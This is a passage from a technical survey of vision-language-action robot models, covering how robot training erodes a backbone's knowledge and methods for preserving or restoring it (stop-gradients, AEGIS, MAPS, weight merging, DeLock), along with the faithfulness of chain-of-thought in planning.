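output = P_b·sg(V_b) + Pₐ·Vₐ

P_b contains the attention weights on the backbone's positions and Pₐ those on the expert's own. The sg operator does not change the forward pass, so the expert still receives everything the backbone computes. In the backward pass, the flow-matching error adjusts only the expert's weights. Because the two losses now train separate sets of weights, there is no trade-off between them to tune, and the paper sets α to 1.

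After training, the expert produces the movement alone, without the robot's software generating action tokens. This allows control at about 10 Hz, compared with 1.3 Hz for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens one at a time. In the trials, π0-FAST took about twice as long to clear a table. Training on both forms of the action takes about 20% more computation.

π0.5 had used a two-stage version of this recipe, in which the backbone first learned from action tokens alone and the developers added the expert later. Knowledge insulation combines the two stages into one.

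### Which ingredient matters most

Action tokens contribute most to training speed and to success on trained tasks. π0, which learns from flow matching alone, needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to clear tables about equally well. The insulated model learned as fast as π0-FAST, which has the tokens but no expert. Token quality also matters, since replacing FAST with simple bins gave a model that was better than flow matching alone but worse than the one with FAST.

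The stop-gradient adds less. Driess and colleagues isolated it with a version they call joint training, which keeps both losses and lets the expert's gradients through. They ran 10 episodes per task for each model, and Physical Intelligence published p-values for the comparisons with the insulated model:

| Compared with the insulated model | Shirt folding | Items in drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training (no stop-gradient) | p = 0.083 | p = 0.049 |
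| π0-FAST (no expert) | p = 0.782 | p = 0.030 |
| π0 (no action tokens) | p = 0.002 | p < 0.001 |
| Frozen backbone | p = 0.001 | p < 0.001 |

The insulated model's lead over joint training is not statistically significant on the shirt task and is barely significant on the drawer task. Its lead over π0 is clear on both. Because the numbers of episodes are equal, these p-values suggest that moving from π0 to joint training accounts for more of the improvement than the stop-gradient does, although a p-value does not measure the size of a difference.

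General image and text data matter most when the robot has to handle unfamiliar objects. When a mobile robot had to move objects it had never seen in training from a counter into an open drawer, removing these data hurt performance more than removing the stop-gradient. Without the data, the stop-gradient helped considerably. Models trained jointly with general data also followed instructions well on several tasks.

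Either remedy can therefore provide much of the other's benefit, and the benefit attributed to each depends on whether the other is present. This is an interaction effect, meaning that the joint effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects. The stop-gradient and the action tokens interact even more strongly. In a model trained only on robot movements, a stop-gradient without action tokens leaves the backbone with no training signal, which effectively freezes it.

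The gains are smaller on public benchmarks. On DROID tasks with a real arm, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On LIBERO, the insulated model without robot pretraining scored slightly lower than π0 in all four suites for which the paper gives both scores. LIBERO may be a poor test of language following, because a model can often infer the task from the scene.

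### The case for letting gradients through

X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an open VLA with about four billion parameters, built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The model shares much of the knowledge-insulation recipe, including action tokens, general image and text data, a flow-matching expert and a mask between the two forms of the action. But it omits the stop-gradient, so the flow-matching error reaches the backbone.

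The experiment compared four ways of training, each starting from the original VLM and a new expert. Each model trained for 70,000 steps, partly on general image and text data. The scores are average progress on five real-robot tasks.

| Training strategy | Action tokens train the backbone | Flow error reaches the backbone | Task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Stop-gradient first, then co-training | Yes | Only in the second stage | 49.6% |
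| Flow matching only | No | Yes | 36.6% |
| Stop-gradient | Yes | No | 31.9% |

The stop-gradient version did worst on every task. Its flow-matching loss also fell more slowly and ended higher, which the developers take to mean that the expert could not fit the demonstrations well with the states it received. All four models scored about the same on questions about images, with the stop-gradient version slightly ahead, so blocking the gradients helped little there.

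The run in the second row helps test whether an untrained expert causes the damage. The expert first trained behind a stop-gradient, so its weights were no longer random when its gradients began to reach the backbone. If random weights were the main problem, this run should have done best, but it scored 7.4 points lower than co-training from the start. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, though not decisively, because the run also had fewer steps of full co-training.

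The X Square Robot team also measured how much each loss changes the backbone. After early training, flow matching accounts for only about 5% of the update, and the two cross-entropy losses account for the rest. The gradients from the action tokens partly align with those from flow matching, while the gradients from general data are largely independent of both. The team concludes that the action tokens account for most of the backbone's adaptation, but that flow matching's small contribution still matters for precise movement. It is surprising that blocking 5% of the update lowers performance by 25 points. Flow matching has a larger share early on, so it may contribute most then, which is also when Driess and colleagues would expect the most harm.

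Both teams agree that action tokens are valuable. In X Square Robot's comparison, adding them to flow matching raised progress by about 20 points. They disagree about the stop-gradient, and several differences between their experiments could explain why. Driess and colleagues found the clearest benefit in instruction following, whereas X Square Robot scored progress through each task. The insulated model's expert may also need more than 70,000 steps to catch up.

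The optimisers may also matter. Wall-OSS-0.5 trains most of its weights with Muon, which rescales each update so that its directions have roughly equal size, and this could change how much harm the expert's gradients do. The most useful experiment would run both recipes with the same tokens, data and optimiser, and measure precision and instruction following separately.

### Removing the conflicting part of the gradient

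A stop-gradient blocks the expert's entire gradient to the backbone, useful or not. In *AEGIS*, Singh (2026) proposes removing only the part of the gradient that pushes the backbone away from its original state.

Before robot training, AEGIS runs the VLM on 3,000 questions about images and records the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of every entry in each layer's vectors. During training it computes the same statistics, μ and σ, on each batch of robot data. The drift of a layer whose vectors have d entries is

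D = (1/d) (‖μ − μ₀‖² + ‖σ − σ₀‖²)

The software then computes two gradients for each layer: g, from the flow-matching loss, and r, from the total drift. A training step moves the weights against g. If g·r is negative, that step would increase the drift, so AEGIS replaces g with

g′ = g − (g·r / ‖r‖²) r

For example, if g = (3, −1) and r = (0, 2), then g·r = −2 and g′ = (3, 0). The update keeps its first entry, and its second entry, the only one that affected the drift, becomes zero. If g·r is zero or positive, AEGIS leaves g unchanged.

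Singh tested this on PaliGemma2-3B with a frozen vision encoder and a four-layer expert, trained on LIBERO for 1,500 steps. None of the runs included general image and text data. With ordinary training, the loss on held-out questions about images rose from 0.392 to over 0.50 within 300 steps and to 0.776 by the end. According to the paper's introduction, the loss doubled within the first 300 steps, but the detailed results show a rise of just over a quarter by then. The early damage is still considerable, since those 300 steps used only 2,400 training samples.

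| Training method | Accuracy on OK-VQA |
|---|---|
| Original VLM | 60.15% |
| Ordinary training | 57.36% |
| Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | 59.32% |
| Stop-gradient with action tokens | 59.61% |
| AEGIS | 60.23% |

Ordinary training lowered the score on OK-VQA, a set of image questions that require outside knowledge, by less than three points. This is a much milder effect than the doubled loss suggests. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, made the drop smaller but did not prevent it. Even the stop-gradient version lost about half a point, because the action tokens also change the backbone.

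Singh attributes the damage to the shape of the gradients, regardless of how well trained the expert is. In one middle layer, 20 directions accounted for more than 92% of the squared norm of the flow-matching gradient, but only about 38% for the question-answering gradient. A robot action here has only seven numbers, while a language model must distinguish hundreds of thousands of tokens. Singh argues that such concentrated updates overwrite features that the language task spreads across many directions. If so, training the expert first would not help much, which fits X Square Robot's result. Repeating the measurement with an already trained expert would test this directly.

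The correction is small. About half of the layers had a conflict at a typical step, but AEGIS removed only 0.62% of the gradient's squared size on average. Singh's explanation is that a small push in a constant direction adds up over many steps.

However, the drift measure compares the model's states on robot images with its states on ordinary photographs, so it is above zero even before any weights change. The total stayed between 712 and 758 throughout training, which suggests that most of it came from the difference in images.

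Singh never ran the policies in simulation or on a robot, which is the main gap in the evidence because a low flow-matching loss doesn't guarantee successful rollouts. AEGIS reduced that loss about as fast as ordinary training, though it added about 40% to the training time. The stop-gradient version had a higher loss, as it did in X Square Robot's experiments. Singh also trained its backbone at a quarter of the learning rate used for the other methods, which may explain part of the difference.

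### Limiting how far each module moves

*MAPS* limits how far the weights can move from their pretrained values, with tight limits on the vision encoders and loose ones on the later language layers.

The method puts the pretrained modules in order, from the first vision layers to the last language layers, and gives module k of n the strength

λₖ = λₘₐₓ (1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1))

The first module gets the full strength λₘₐₓ and the last gets zero. New parts, such as the action head, have no pretrained values to stay near, so they train freely. After an ordinary training step has produced new weights θ̃, the software can pull them back towards the pretrained weights θ₀:

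θ = θ̃ − λₖ r (θ̃ − θ₀)

Here r is the share of the current distance from θ₀ that the latest step added. Suppose a step takes a module from a distance of 10 to 12, so r = 2/12. With λₖ = 1 the pull brings it back to 10, and with λₖ = 0.5 to 11. The software applies the pull only when, according to the gradient, moving back towards θ₀ would lower the loss. The paper's best setting for λₘₐₓ on LIBERO was 0.5.

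Unlike AEGIS, this method has results from a real robot. With MiniVLA-OFT on a Franka arm, it raised successes from 16 to 29 out of 40 on tasks from the demonstrations, and from 10 to 21 out of 40 on variants with changed objects or positions. On SimplerEnv, it raised the same model's average from 13.5% to 30.0% on familiar tasks and from 8.9% to 35.8% on new scenes and objects. It helped stronger models less. For MiniVLA-VQ, which outputs action tokens, the average fell from 44.0% to 42.5% on familiar tasks and rose from 32.9% to 34.4% on new scenes and objects.

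The paper's freezing tests suggest that much of this gain does not require a graduated schedule. Freezing only the DINOv2 encoder of MiniVLA-OFT gave 30.5% on SimplerEnv's familiar tasks, as good as the full method. Here too, a frozen encoder helped, although the fully trained model was so weak that almost any limit on its training might have improved it. On LIBERO-90, freezing the early language layers of VLA-Adapter raised success from 83% to 91%, compared with 88% for the full method. Freezing the same layers in MiniVLA-OFT lowered its SimplerEnv score to zero. The best part to freeze depends on the model and the benchmark, and the practical advantage of *MAPS* may be that a developer doesn't have to find that part by trial and error.

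This check uses only the gradient of the action loss, so the method cannot detect harm to the backbone's handling of language. A language layer near the end of the order can change almost freely, so an expert's gradients could still disrupt how that layer handles language. The experiments also do not show how well the limits work against a flow-matching expert like π0's, because the models tested predict actions by regression or as tokens.

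### What a stop-gradient does for modularity

During training, a stop-gradient lets the expert use the backbone's features but keeps the expert's loss from changing the backbone. Any change in the backbone must therefore come from the losses on text and action tokens. If a model trained this way starts to confuse spoons with forks, a developer can rule out the flow-matching loss as the direct cause and look at the token losses or the data. The developer could also save the backbone and train a second expert on it, perhaps a faster one, without affecting what the backbone has learned.

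The expert still depends on the backbone's internal states. In the model of Driess and colleagues, the expert attends to all 18 layers, each of which supplies a key and a value of 256 numbers for every position. That makes 9,216 numbers per image patch, or about 2.4 million for an image with 256 patches. If a developer retrained the backbone with the data in a different random order, it might answer every question as before but arrange those numbers differently. The old expert would then receive inputs it had never trained on. A conventional planner that receives a table of coordinates does not have this problem.

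The action tokens also don't reliably show what the expert is about to do. The backbone could output them during a rollout, and an engineer could decode them into a predicted movement, but the mask prevents the expert from attending to them, and no term in the loss penalises a disagreement between the tokens and the expert's action. The two tend to agree because both are learned from the same demonstrations. In an unfamiliar scene, the tokens could encode a reach for the spoon while the expert moves the arm towards the trash.

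## What knowledge survives robot training, and how it is restored

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on new data that do not exercise them. Suppose a VLM can tell a dirty cup from a clean one, but the VLA built from it fails a test of this ability. Robot training may have erased the distinction, so that no layer separates the two kinds of cup. The backbone may instead still represent the distinction, while the action output does not use it. Or the model may still be able to act on the distinction but no longer be able to put it into words. A robot that puts dirty cups back in the cupboard has one of the first two problems, but a written test would show a failure in all three cases.

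### Early evidence

PaLM-E (2023) measured forgetting by comparing each model's language generation with that of the PaLM model it was built from. After multimodal training, the 12-billion-parameter version lost 87.3% of its language-generation performance, while the 562-billion-parameter version lost only 3.9%. Most current VLAs are smaller than either. However, robot data made up only 8.9% of PaLM-E's full training mixture, so the result does not show how much forgetting robot data causes on its own.

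RT-2 compared three ways of training a controller: from random weights, by fine-tuning a VLM on robot data alone, and by co-training, which mixes general image and text data into robot training. Training from random weights worked so badly at five billion parameters that RT-2 did not try it at 55 billion. Co-training generalised better than fine-tuning at both sizes. This suggests that continuing to train on general data preserves something useful, but RT-2 measured the robot's success and did not test what the model still knew.

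### Why written tests exaggerate the loss

*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA on 12 sets of questions about images, and OpenVLA scored zero on ten of them. One of the ten was AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams, on which Prismatic, the VLM behind OpenVLA, had scored 54.6%. Guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right, so a score of zero means that OpenVLA was not giving usable answers. Its robot training had counted only action tokens towards the loss, so nothing in the loss preserved its ability to answer in words.

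To find out what such a model still knows, researchers need questions that it can answer by moving.

### Answering by placing a cube

*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a test of this kind called Act2Answer. Each task starts from a question in an existing VLM benchmark, such as which of two photographs shows drier grass. A language model rewrites the question as a short instruction to put a cube on the correct picture, and a person checks the wording. The simulator lays the two pictures on a table as tiles, and the robot arm has to place the cube on one of them. The answer counts as correct if the cube ends up within a set distance of the correct tile's centre.

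Every question runs twice, with the tiles swapped the second time, so a robot that always goes left scores 50%. The 1,720 questions cover 12 categories and produce 3,440 episodes. Most categories have 300 episodes, so scores between about 44% and 56% are indistinguishable from guessing. For celebrities, with 140 episodes, the range is about 42% to 58%.

The study covers seven VLAs and nine VLMs. The VLMs answer in text, by stating whether they can see the named thing and on which side. The paper gives category scores for six of the VLAs, shown here with Prismatic for comparison:

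| Category | Prismatic (text) | OpenVLA | π0 | SpatialVLA | InternVLA-M1 | Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96% | 89% | 86% | 87% | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Shape | 85% | 64% | 49% | 83% | 66% | 82% | 81% |
| Emotion | 82% | 48% | 51% | 47% | 53% | 63% | 72% |
| Attribute | 59% | 51% | 50% | 48% | 49% | 52% | 63% |
| State | 61% | 49% | 48% | 50% | 53% | 50% | 59% |
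| Symmetry | 67% | 45% | 46% | 45% | 43% | 58% | 37% |
| Counting | 52% | 48% | 50% | 52% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Time | 96% | 49% | 48% | 46% | 49% | 52% | 77% |
| Public signs | 75% | 49% | 46% | 51% | 54% | 64% | 88% |
| Traffic signs | 76% | 46% | 48% | 57% | 53% | 57% | 80% |
| Celebrities | 99% | 50% | 38% | 55% | 52% | 68% | 94% |
| Living things | 82% | 52% | 45% | 49% | 58% | 56% | 77% |

All six models, including OpenVLA, can act on colour, so OpenVLA kept some knowledge despite its zero scores on the written tests. On clocks and celebrities, however, OpenVLA is at chance, while Prismatic is almost perfect. The counting results can't show whether OpenVLA forgot anything, because Prismatic was already close to chance.

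Further fine-tuning can cause a model to lose more knowledge. When Kachaev and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on demonstrations from a small pick-and-place dataset, its colour score fell from 89% to 82% and its shape score from 64% to 53%. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of task left both scores almost unchanged, at 88% and 61%.

### What the scores leave confounded

Magma, Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 and InternVLA-M1 were trained partly on general image and text data, while OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0 were trained almost entirely on robot data. The co-trained group does better on average, but Magma accounts for much of the difference. Averaged over the 12 categories, Magma scores 72% and Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 62%. InternVLA-M1 scores 56%, the same as SpatialVLA, which was not co-trained. The models also differ in their backbones, robot data and action outputs, so the comparison can show only an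 association between co-training and higher scores.

A score near 50% may also reflect a bias toward one side rather than a lack of knowledge. On symmetry, SpatialVLA was right 90% of the time in one arrangement of the tiles and never in the other, which suggests that it went to the same side almost regardless of the question. A robot with this bias would score close to chance whatever its backbone represented. Scores also depend on physical details. With the same question, making the tiles 40% larger lowered OpenVLA's colour score from 89% to 71% and π0's from 86% to 67%.

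The VLM baseline can understate what the VLM knows. PaliGemma, the VLM that π0 is built on, scored 47% on colour when answering in text, while π0 scored 86% by moving a cube. Robot training is unlikely to have taught π0 what colours are, so PaliGemma's low score probably reflects trouble with the question format. Wording affects stronger VLMs too. Qwen3-8B's score on emotion fell from 86% to 55% when the prompt resembled a robot instruction. Kachaev and colleagues put the typical gap between VLMs and their VLAs at 20 to 40 points, but some of that gap comes from asking the two kinds of model different questions in different ways.

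### Looking for the answer inside the model

The same study used linear probes to check whether the answer was present inside the VLAs. For each layer, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which side of the table held the correct picture. They did this for the backbone and for the part that produces actions, including every denoising step if the model had several. They then calculated

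retention = (best accuracy in the action part − 50%) / (best accuracy in the backbone − 50%)

For π0, the best probe accuracy averaged 65.0% in the backbone and 55.4% in the action part, a retention of about 0.36. For OpenVLA, the averages were 68.7% and 64.6%, a retention of 0.77. Magma had the highest retention, at 0.87. Accuracy generally peaked in the backbone's middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones. The probes covered categories such as emotion and object state, in which OpenVLA and π0 had placed the cube no better than chance. The backbones therefore contained some information about the answer that the robots' choices did not reflect.

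Kachaev and colleagues see this as a bottleneck between meaning and movement. But the fall in the late layers cannot be the whole explanation, because π0 has the lowest retention of the six models probed even though its action expert attends to every layer of the backbone, including the middle ones.

The probes are also uncertain evidence of what the models know. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it could learn to recognise a smile from general facial features even if the VLA had no usable concept of happiness. Picking the best of many layers also raises the reported accuracy somewhat. Most importantly, the study does not report the same probes for the original VLMs, so it is unclear how much information robot training removed, or whether the signal already weakened in the late layers beforehand.

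### Co-training as a repair

Co-training is meant to prevent forgetting by having the model keep answering questions about images during robot training, so that the loss penalises it for getting worse at them. The method doesn't need a new architecture, but developers have to choose the proportion of general data, and each proportion they try requires an expensive training run.

Including general data in the training mixture also does not guarantee that a finished VLA can answer general questions. Hancock and colleagues tested two co-trained VLAs on questions about scanned documents. MolmoAct scored 58.7% and π0.5 scored 4.6%. Some of that difference may come from the test, since both models expect several camera views and received only one image.

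### Describing movements in words

Hancock and colleagues tried to avoid the damage by making robot data look more like the text a VLM already produces. Their method, VLM2VLA, writes each movement as ordinary numbers. For example, the list [−0.002, −0.004, −0.023, 1.0] moves the arm 2 millimetres back, 4 millimetres to the right and 2.3 centimetres down with the gripper open. Before any robot training, Gemma 3, the VLM they used, gives such text a much higher probability than rarely used tokens that stand for movements. Training should therefore need to change the model less.

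The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 to divide recordings from BridgeData V2 into steps and describe each one in text, with a subtask such as "move to the lid handle", a rough plan of which directions to move in, and the movements themselves. The relabelling cost about $900. They then trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on this text with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed. They did not need to include general image and text data in the training.

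The resulting model kept at least 85% of Gemma's score on every set of image questions. Hancock and colleagues tested whether the wording of the actions was responsible by training a second version on the same data, with only the digits in the movements replaced by ten of Gemma's least likely tokens. This version retained about as much. On questions about text in photographs, Gemma scored 68.9%, the version with ordinary numbers 64.9% and the version with rare tokens 64.2%. LoRA therefore seems to account for most of the retention.

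The wording mattered more for what the robot did. One task was to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who does not appear in the robot data. The version with ordinary numbers succeeded in 60% of 30 trials, and the one with rare tokens in 30%. Both answered questions about images equally well, so a good score on those questions did not ensure that the robot could use the knowledge. The version with rare tokens also had trouble with instructions in Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi, where the plans it wrote before outputting any movement often failed to name the right object.

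OpenVLA did best on the two simplest tasks, probably because it had trained on far more robot data. VLM2VLA is also slow, taking a median of 6.1 seconds for each plan and its movements. It controls only the gripper's position and opening, not its rotation, and it depends on a separate Gemini model to judge whether each subtask has succeeded. The experiment shows that familiar wording can help a robot use its backbone's knowledge, but the system is far from practical for tasks such as folding a shirt.

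### Merging the old weights with the new

If a VLA already exists, developers can try to restore its lost abilities from the VLM it came from. The simplest form of weight merging takes a weighted average of the two models. For a weight matrix in layer l, let Δ be the change that robot training made:

Δ = θ_VLA − θ_VLM

θ_merged = θ_VLM + αΔ

Setting α = 0 gives the original VLM and α = 1 gives the VLA, but intermediate values work badly. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) averaged PaliGemma with π0-FAST, and the merged model failed every task on LIBERO at α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.9 it succeeded in about 12% of trials and had lost nearly all its ability to answer questions.

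Their own method splits each change into many parts and decides separately how much of each to keep. Singular value decomposition rewrites Δ as a sum of simple matrices, ordered from the largest to the smallest:

Δ = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each part responds to one direction in the layer's input, vₖ, and adds to one direction in its output, uₖ, while σₖ gives its size. The merged matrix is

θ_merged = θ_VLM + Σₖ αₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

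where every αₖ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose robot training made two changes to a layer, a large one of size 3 that disrupts language and a small one of size 0.5 that the arm needs. A single α of 0.5 leaves half of the disruption and removes half of what the arm needs. Setting α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 removes the first change and keeps the second.

The method trains only the αₖ, about 380,000 numbers for a model with three billion parameters. It uses 5,000 examples of the VLA's own actions on LIBERO and 5,000 captions that PaliGemma wrote for the same scenes. The loss penalises errors on both, as well as departures from the VLM's text output and the VLA's action output. Training takes about three hours on one H100 GPU.

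| Model | VQAv2 accuracy | LIBERO success (average of three suites) |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 9.9% | 80.0% |
| π0-FAST merged, one α per part | 28.9% | 71.4% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 91.3% |
| π0.5 merged, one α per layer | 38.2% | 4.3% |
| π0.5 merged, one α per part | 48.7% | 90.2% |

The merged π0.5 recovered most of PaliGemma's accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about ordinary photographs, even though the αₖ were trained only on captions of simulated scenes. It lost almost nothing on LIBERO but more on three simulated kitchen tasks, where it averaged 45% compared with 51% for the original.

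The method brings back weights from the original VLM, so its success does not show that the VLA still contained the knowledge. The experiments also don't show that the robot uses the restored knowledge when it acts. Aissi and colleagues tested language with written answers and control with ordinary benchmark tasks, so a robot running the merged model might describe a dirty cup correctly and still put it in the cupboard. Checking this would require running a test like Act2Answer on the merged model.

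### Which weight changes the robot needs

The trained values of αₖ suggest that control depends more on the smaller changes made by robot training than on the largest ones. In the merged π0.5, the average αₖ was zero for the 200 largest parts of each change and rose to about 0.8 among the much smaller parts. Although the method had discarded the largest parts, the arm still succeeded in 90% of trials.

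Aissi and colleagues also tried keeping only the largest parts and resetting the rest to the VLM's values. With 16 parts per matrix, the model wrote good captions but failed every task. It needed 256 parts to reach 64% success and 1,024 to exceed 90%. They conclude that control depends on many small changes, while the changes relevant to language are concentrated in a few large parts. The first conclusion fits the data well, but this test is weak evidence for the second, because a model that keeps only 16 parts per matrix is almost the original VLM and should write good captions anyway. The zeros among the trained αₖ are better evidence for the second conclusion.

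Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models*, approached the question by deleting parts of the network. They measured how far each attention head or channel had moved from its value in the VLM, relative to its original size:

relative change = ‖W_VLA − W_VLM‖ / ‖W_VLM‖

The layers that changed most differed between models. In OpenVLA's language layers, most of the change was in the first layer and the last eight. In π0.5, the first layer changed least and the next nine changed a great deal. The researchers then removed either the most changed or the least changed units and, without retraining, ran the robot on LIBERO's spatial tasks.

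| Part of the model | Share removed | Success without the most changed units | Success without the least changed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (84.7% intact): language attention heads | 12.5% | 84.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA: language feed-forward channels | 20% | 72.0% | 2.7% |
| OpenVLA: DINOv2 attention heads | 12.5% | 1.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenVLA: DINOv2 feed-forward channels | 20% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
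| OpenVLA: projector channels | 30% | 0.0% | 54.0% |
| π0.5 (98.8% intact): language attention heads | 20% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5: language feed-forward channels | 50% | 95.0% | 5.0% |

In the language layers of both models, the robot still worked without many of the units that had changed most, but removing those that had barely changed made it fail. Much of what the robot needs therefore seems to be inherited from the VLM. In the attention heads of DINOv2 and the projector, by contrast, the units that had changed most were the more important ones. This fits the evidence that vision encoders have to adapt to robot control.

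However, the measure divides by a unit's original size, so units with large weights tend to count as little changed, and deleting large weights may do more harm regardless of how much training changed them. Deletion also removes both the inherited part of a weight and the part that robot training added, whereas resetting a unit to its VLM value would remove only the added part. The merging experiment does something close to such a reset, and it also suggests that the largest changes in a VLA are dispensable. Both studies measured success mainly on LIBERO, so the large changes may still matter for other tasks.

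When Zhang and colleagues removed 20% of OpenVLA's language channels, success rates ranged from 1.5% to 76.3%, depending on which channels they chose. After further training, every version reached about 86%. A developer who removes a component and retrains the model before testing it would therefore mostly measure how well the remaining weights can compensate, not how important the component was.

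### Robots that stop responding to new instructions

A finished VLA can also forget when users adapt it to their own task. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations of a single task, such as putting bread on a plate. Ordinary fine-tuning can produce what they call lock-in, where the robot learns the skill but keeps applying it to the same target when the instruction changes. In concept lock-in, it picks up the bread when asked for an apple. In spatial lock-in, it picks up the right-hand cup when asked for the left-hand one.

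Their remedy, DeLock, has two parts. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty for moving the vision encoder's weights θᵥ away from their earlier values:

L = L_action + λ ‖θᵥ − θᵥ,ₚᵣₑ‖²

When the robot acts, DeLock runs the model twice at every denoising step, once with the instruction from training and once with the new one. It then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

v = v_old + w (v_new − v_old)

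Suppose the two entries of v give the pull towards the right-hand and the left-hand cup. The model predicts (1, 0) with the old instruction and (0.8, 0.2) with the new one. The new instruction has an effect, but it is too weak to change the outcome, so the arm would still go right. With w = 5, the result is (0, 1), and the arm goes left.

Huang and colleagues tested the parts of DeLock separately, with 20 trials per task. The table adds up their results but leaves out a door-opening task that combines both kinds of lock-in. On that task, the full method succeeded in 13 of 20 trials with the new instruction.

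| Version | Original instructions | New object or colour | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLock | 118/120 | 55/60 | 38/60 |
| Without the contrast between instructions | 118/120 | 50/60 | 0/60 |
| Without the penalty on the encoder | 113/120 | 18/60 | 0/60 |
| Encoder frozen instead | 107/120 | 43/60 | 21/60 |
| RETAIN (weight merging) | 115/120 | 9/60 | 2/60 |

The problem barely shows in scores on the original instructions. For new objects and colours, protecting the encoder accounts for most of the improvement, which suggests that unrestricted fine-tuning damages the visual features that connect a word to an object. For new positions, the robot also needed a contrast between instructions. Without it, the robot never went to the new position, even with a protected encoder, and adding it raised success to 38 of 60. The contrast adds no outside knowledge, so the model must still have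 represented something about left and right that its ordinary action output did not use. Freezing the encoder completely was worse than letting it change slightly, even on the original instructions.

RETAIN averages the VLA's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Its poor results show that simple averaging does not restore control by language here, although the comparison is not entirely fair because RETAIN fine-tuned all the weights, while DeLock used LoRA for the language layers and the action expert. The DeLock paper also gives no success counts for ordinary fine-tuning without either part of DeLock, so the size of the original problem is less clear than the effect of removing each part.

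Most of the position tests offered only two targets, so a method that only pushed the arm away from its trained target might have reached the other one by accident. To check this, Huang and colleagues misspelled the new instruction as "put mug on write plate". The robot went back to the left-hand plate it had been trained on, which suggests that the contrast works only when the new instruction has a meaning the model can use. DeLock also needs the user to specify the old instruction in advance. This is easy after training on one task but would be harder for a robot that has learned hundreds.

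## Systems that keep a readable boundary between planning and control

When a robot fails to follow an instruction, an engineer wants to know whether it chose the wrong goal or failed to carry out the right one. In most VLAs, only vectors connect planning to control, so the engineer has no readable record of the chosen goal. In some designs, the planner instead writes a message, usually text, for the controller to act on. The message helps with diagnosis only if it governs the action, and experiments that edit or delete it give mixed results on whether it does.

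### Assigning a failure to the plan or its execution

PaLM-E, an early example, passed written subgoals to separate low-level policies. Suppose someone asks for the spoon and the arm picks up a fork. If the logged subgoal is "pick up the fork", the planner made the mistake, and if it is "pick up the spoon", the low-level policy did. An engineer can confirm this by typing in the correct subgoal and running the policy alone.

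Some failures cannot be attributed to either the planner or the policies. In Driess and colleagues' system, the policies could perform only a small set of skills, and the planner had to learn which ones from its training data and prompt. If the planner writes "slide the spoon out from under the plate" and no policy can do that, the robot fails even though the plan is sensible and the policies work as designed. The planner also receives new images as the robot works, so it can repeat a subgoal after a missed grasp. This makes the robot more reliable, but a weak low-level policy may then go unnoticed when a rollout succeeds.

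Kadam and Parsa describe such hierarchical systems with a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of a message z and an action chunk A is

p(z, A | I, q, ℓ) = p_high(z | I, ℓ) · p_low(A | I, q, z)

where I stands for the images, q for the robot's joint positions and ℓ for the instruction. The instruction does not appear in the second factor, so it can affect the movement only through the message. The images do appear there, so a low-level policy can still ignore the message and do whatever the scene suggests.

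Later systems differ in what the planner passes to the controller and in how separate the two are. Hi Robot takes open-ended requests and spoken or typed corrections from a user and writes subtasks for a π0 controller. HAMSTER draws a path across the camera image for another policy to follow.

π0.5 writes its subtask and produces the movement within one network. The subtask still gives developers a separate step to train. As Stulp and colleagues point out, they can teach it with examples from the web or from people who guide a robot through a long task step by step. Gemini Robotics 1.5 alternates between written reasoning and actions.

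Putting both steps in one network can weaken the boundary. If the action output can attend to the original instruction as well as the text, the second factor becomes p(A | z, I, q, ℓ), and the instruction can influence the actions without passing through the text.

### Embodied chain-of-thought

Chain-of-thought is text that a language model writes before its answer. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA to write such text before each action, giving a plan, the current subtask, the next motion, the locations of objects in the image and the position of the gripper.

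The survey by Kadam and Parsa reports that this method raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28%, meaning 28 percentage points. The baseline was a version of OpenVLA trained on the same Bridge recordings, not the released model. Reasoning raised success from 44% to 66% in one set of results and from 30% to 64% in another, an average gain of 28 points. A version that reasoned only about subtasks reached 48%, so the details about positions and movements seem to matter.

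When people corrected the text once per rollout, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. Editing the text can therefore usefully change the movement, but this does not show that the model's unedited text explains what it normally does.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the action, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. Its strict test of faithfulness is to change the reasoning and check whether the action changes to match. If an experimenter overwrites "keep to the lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, even though the camera image suggests going straight.

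Agreement between a model's text and its action does not show that the text guided the action, because the model could choose a right turn from the image alone and then write a matching explanation. Foutter and colleagues had a person compare two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model from NVIDIA, on 200 scenes. The version with additional reinforcement learning often predicted a path closer to the expert driver's even when its reasoning was no better, or was worse, so better explanations cannot account for the improvement in those scenes.

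### Editing the text and watching the robot

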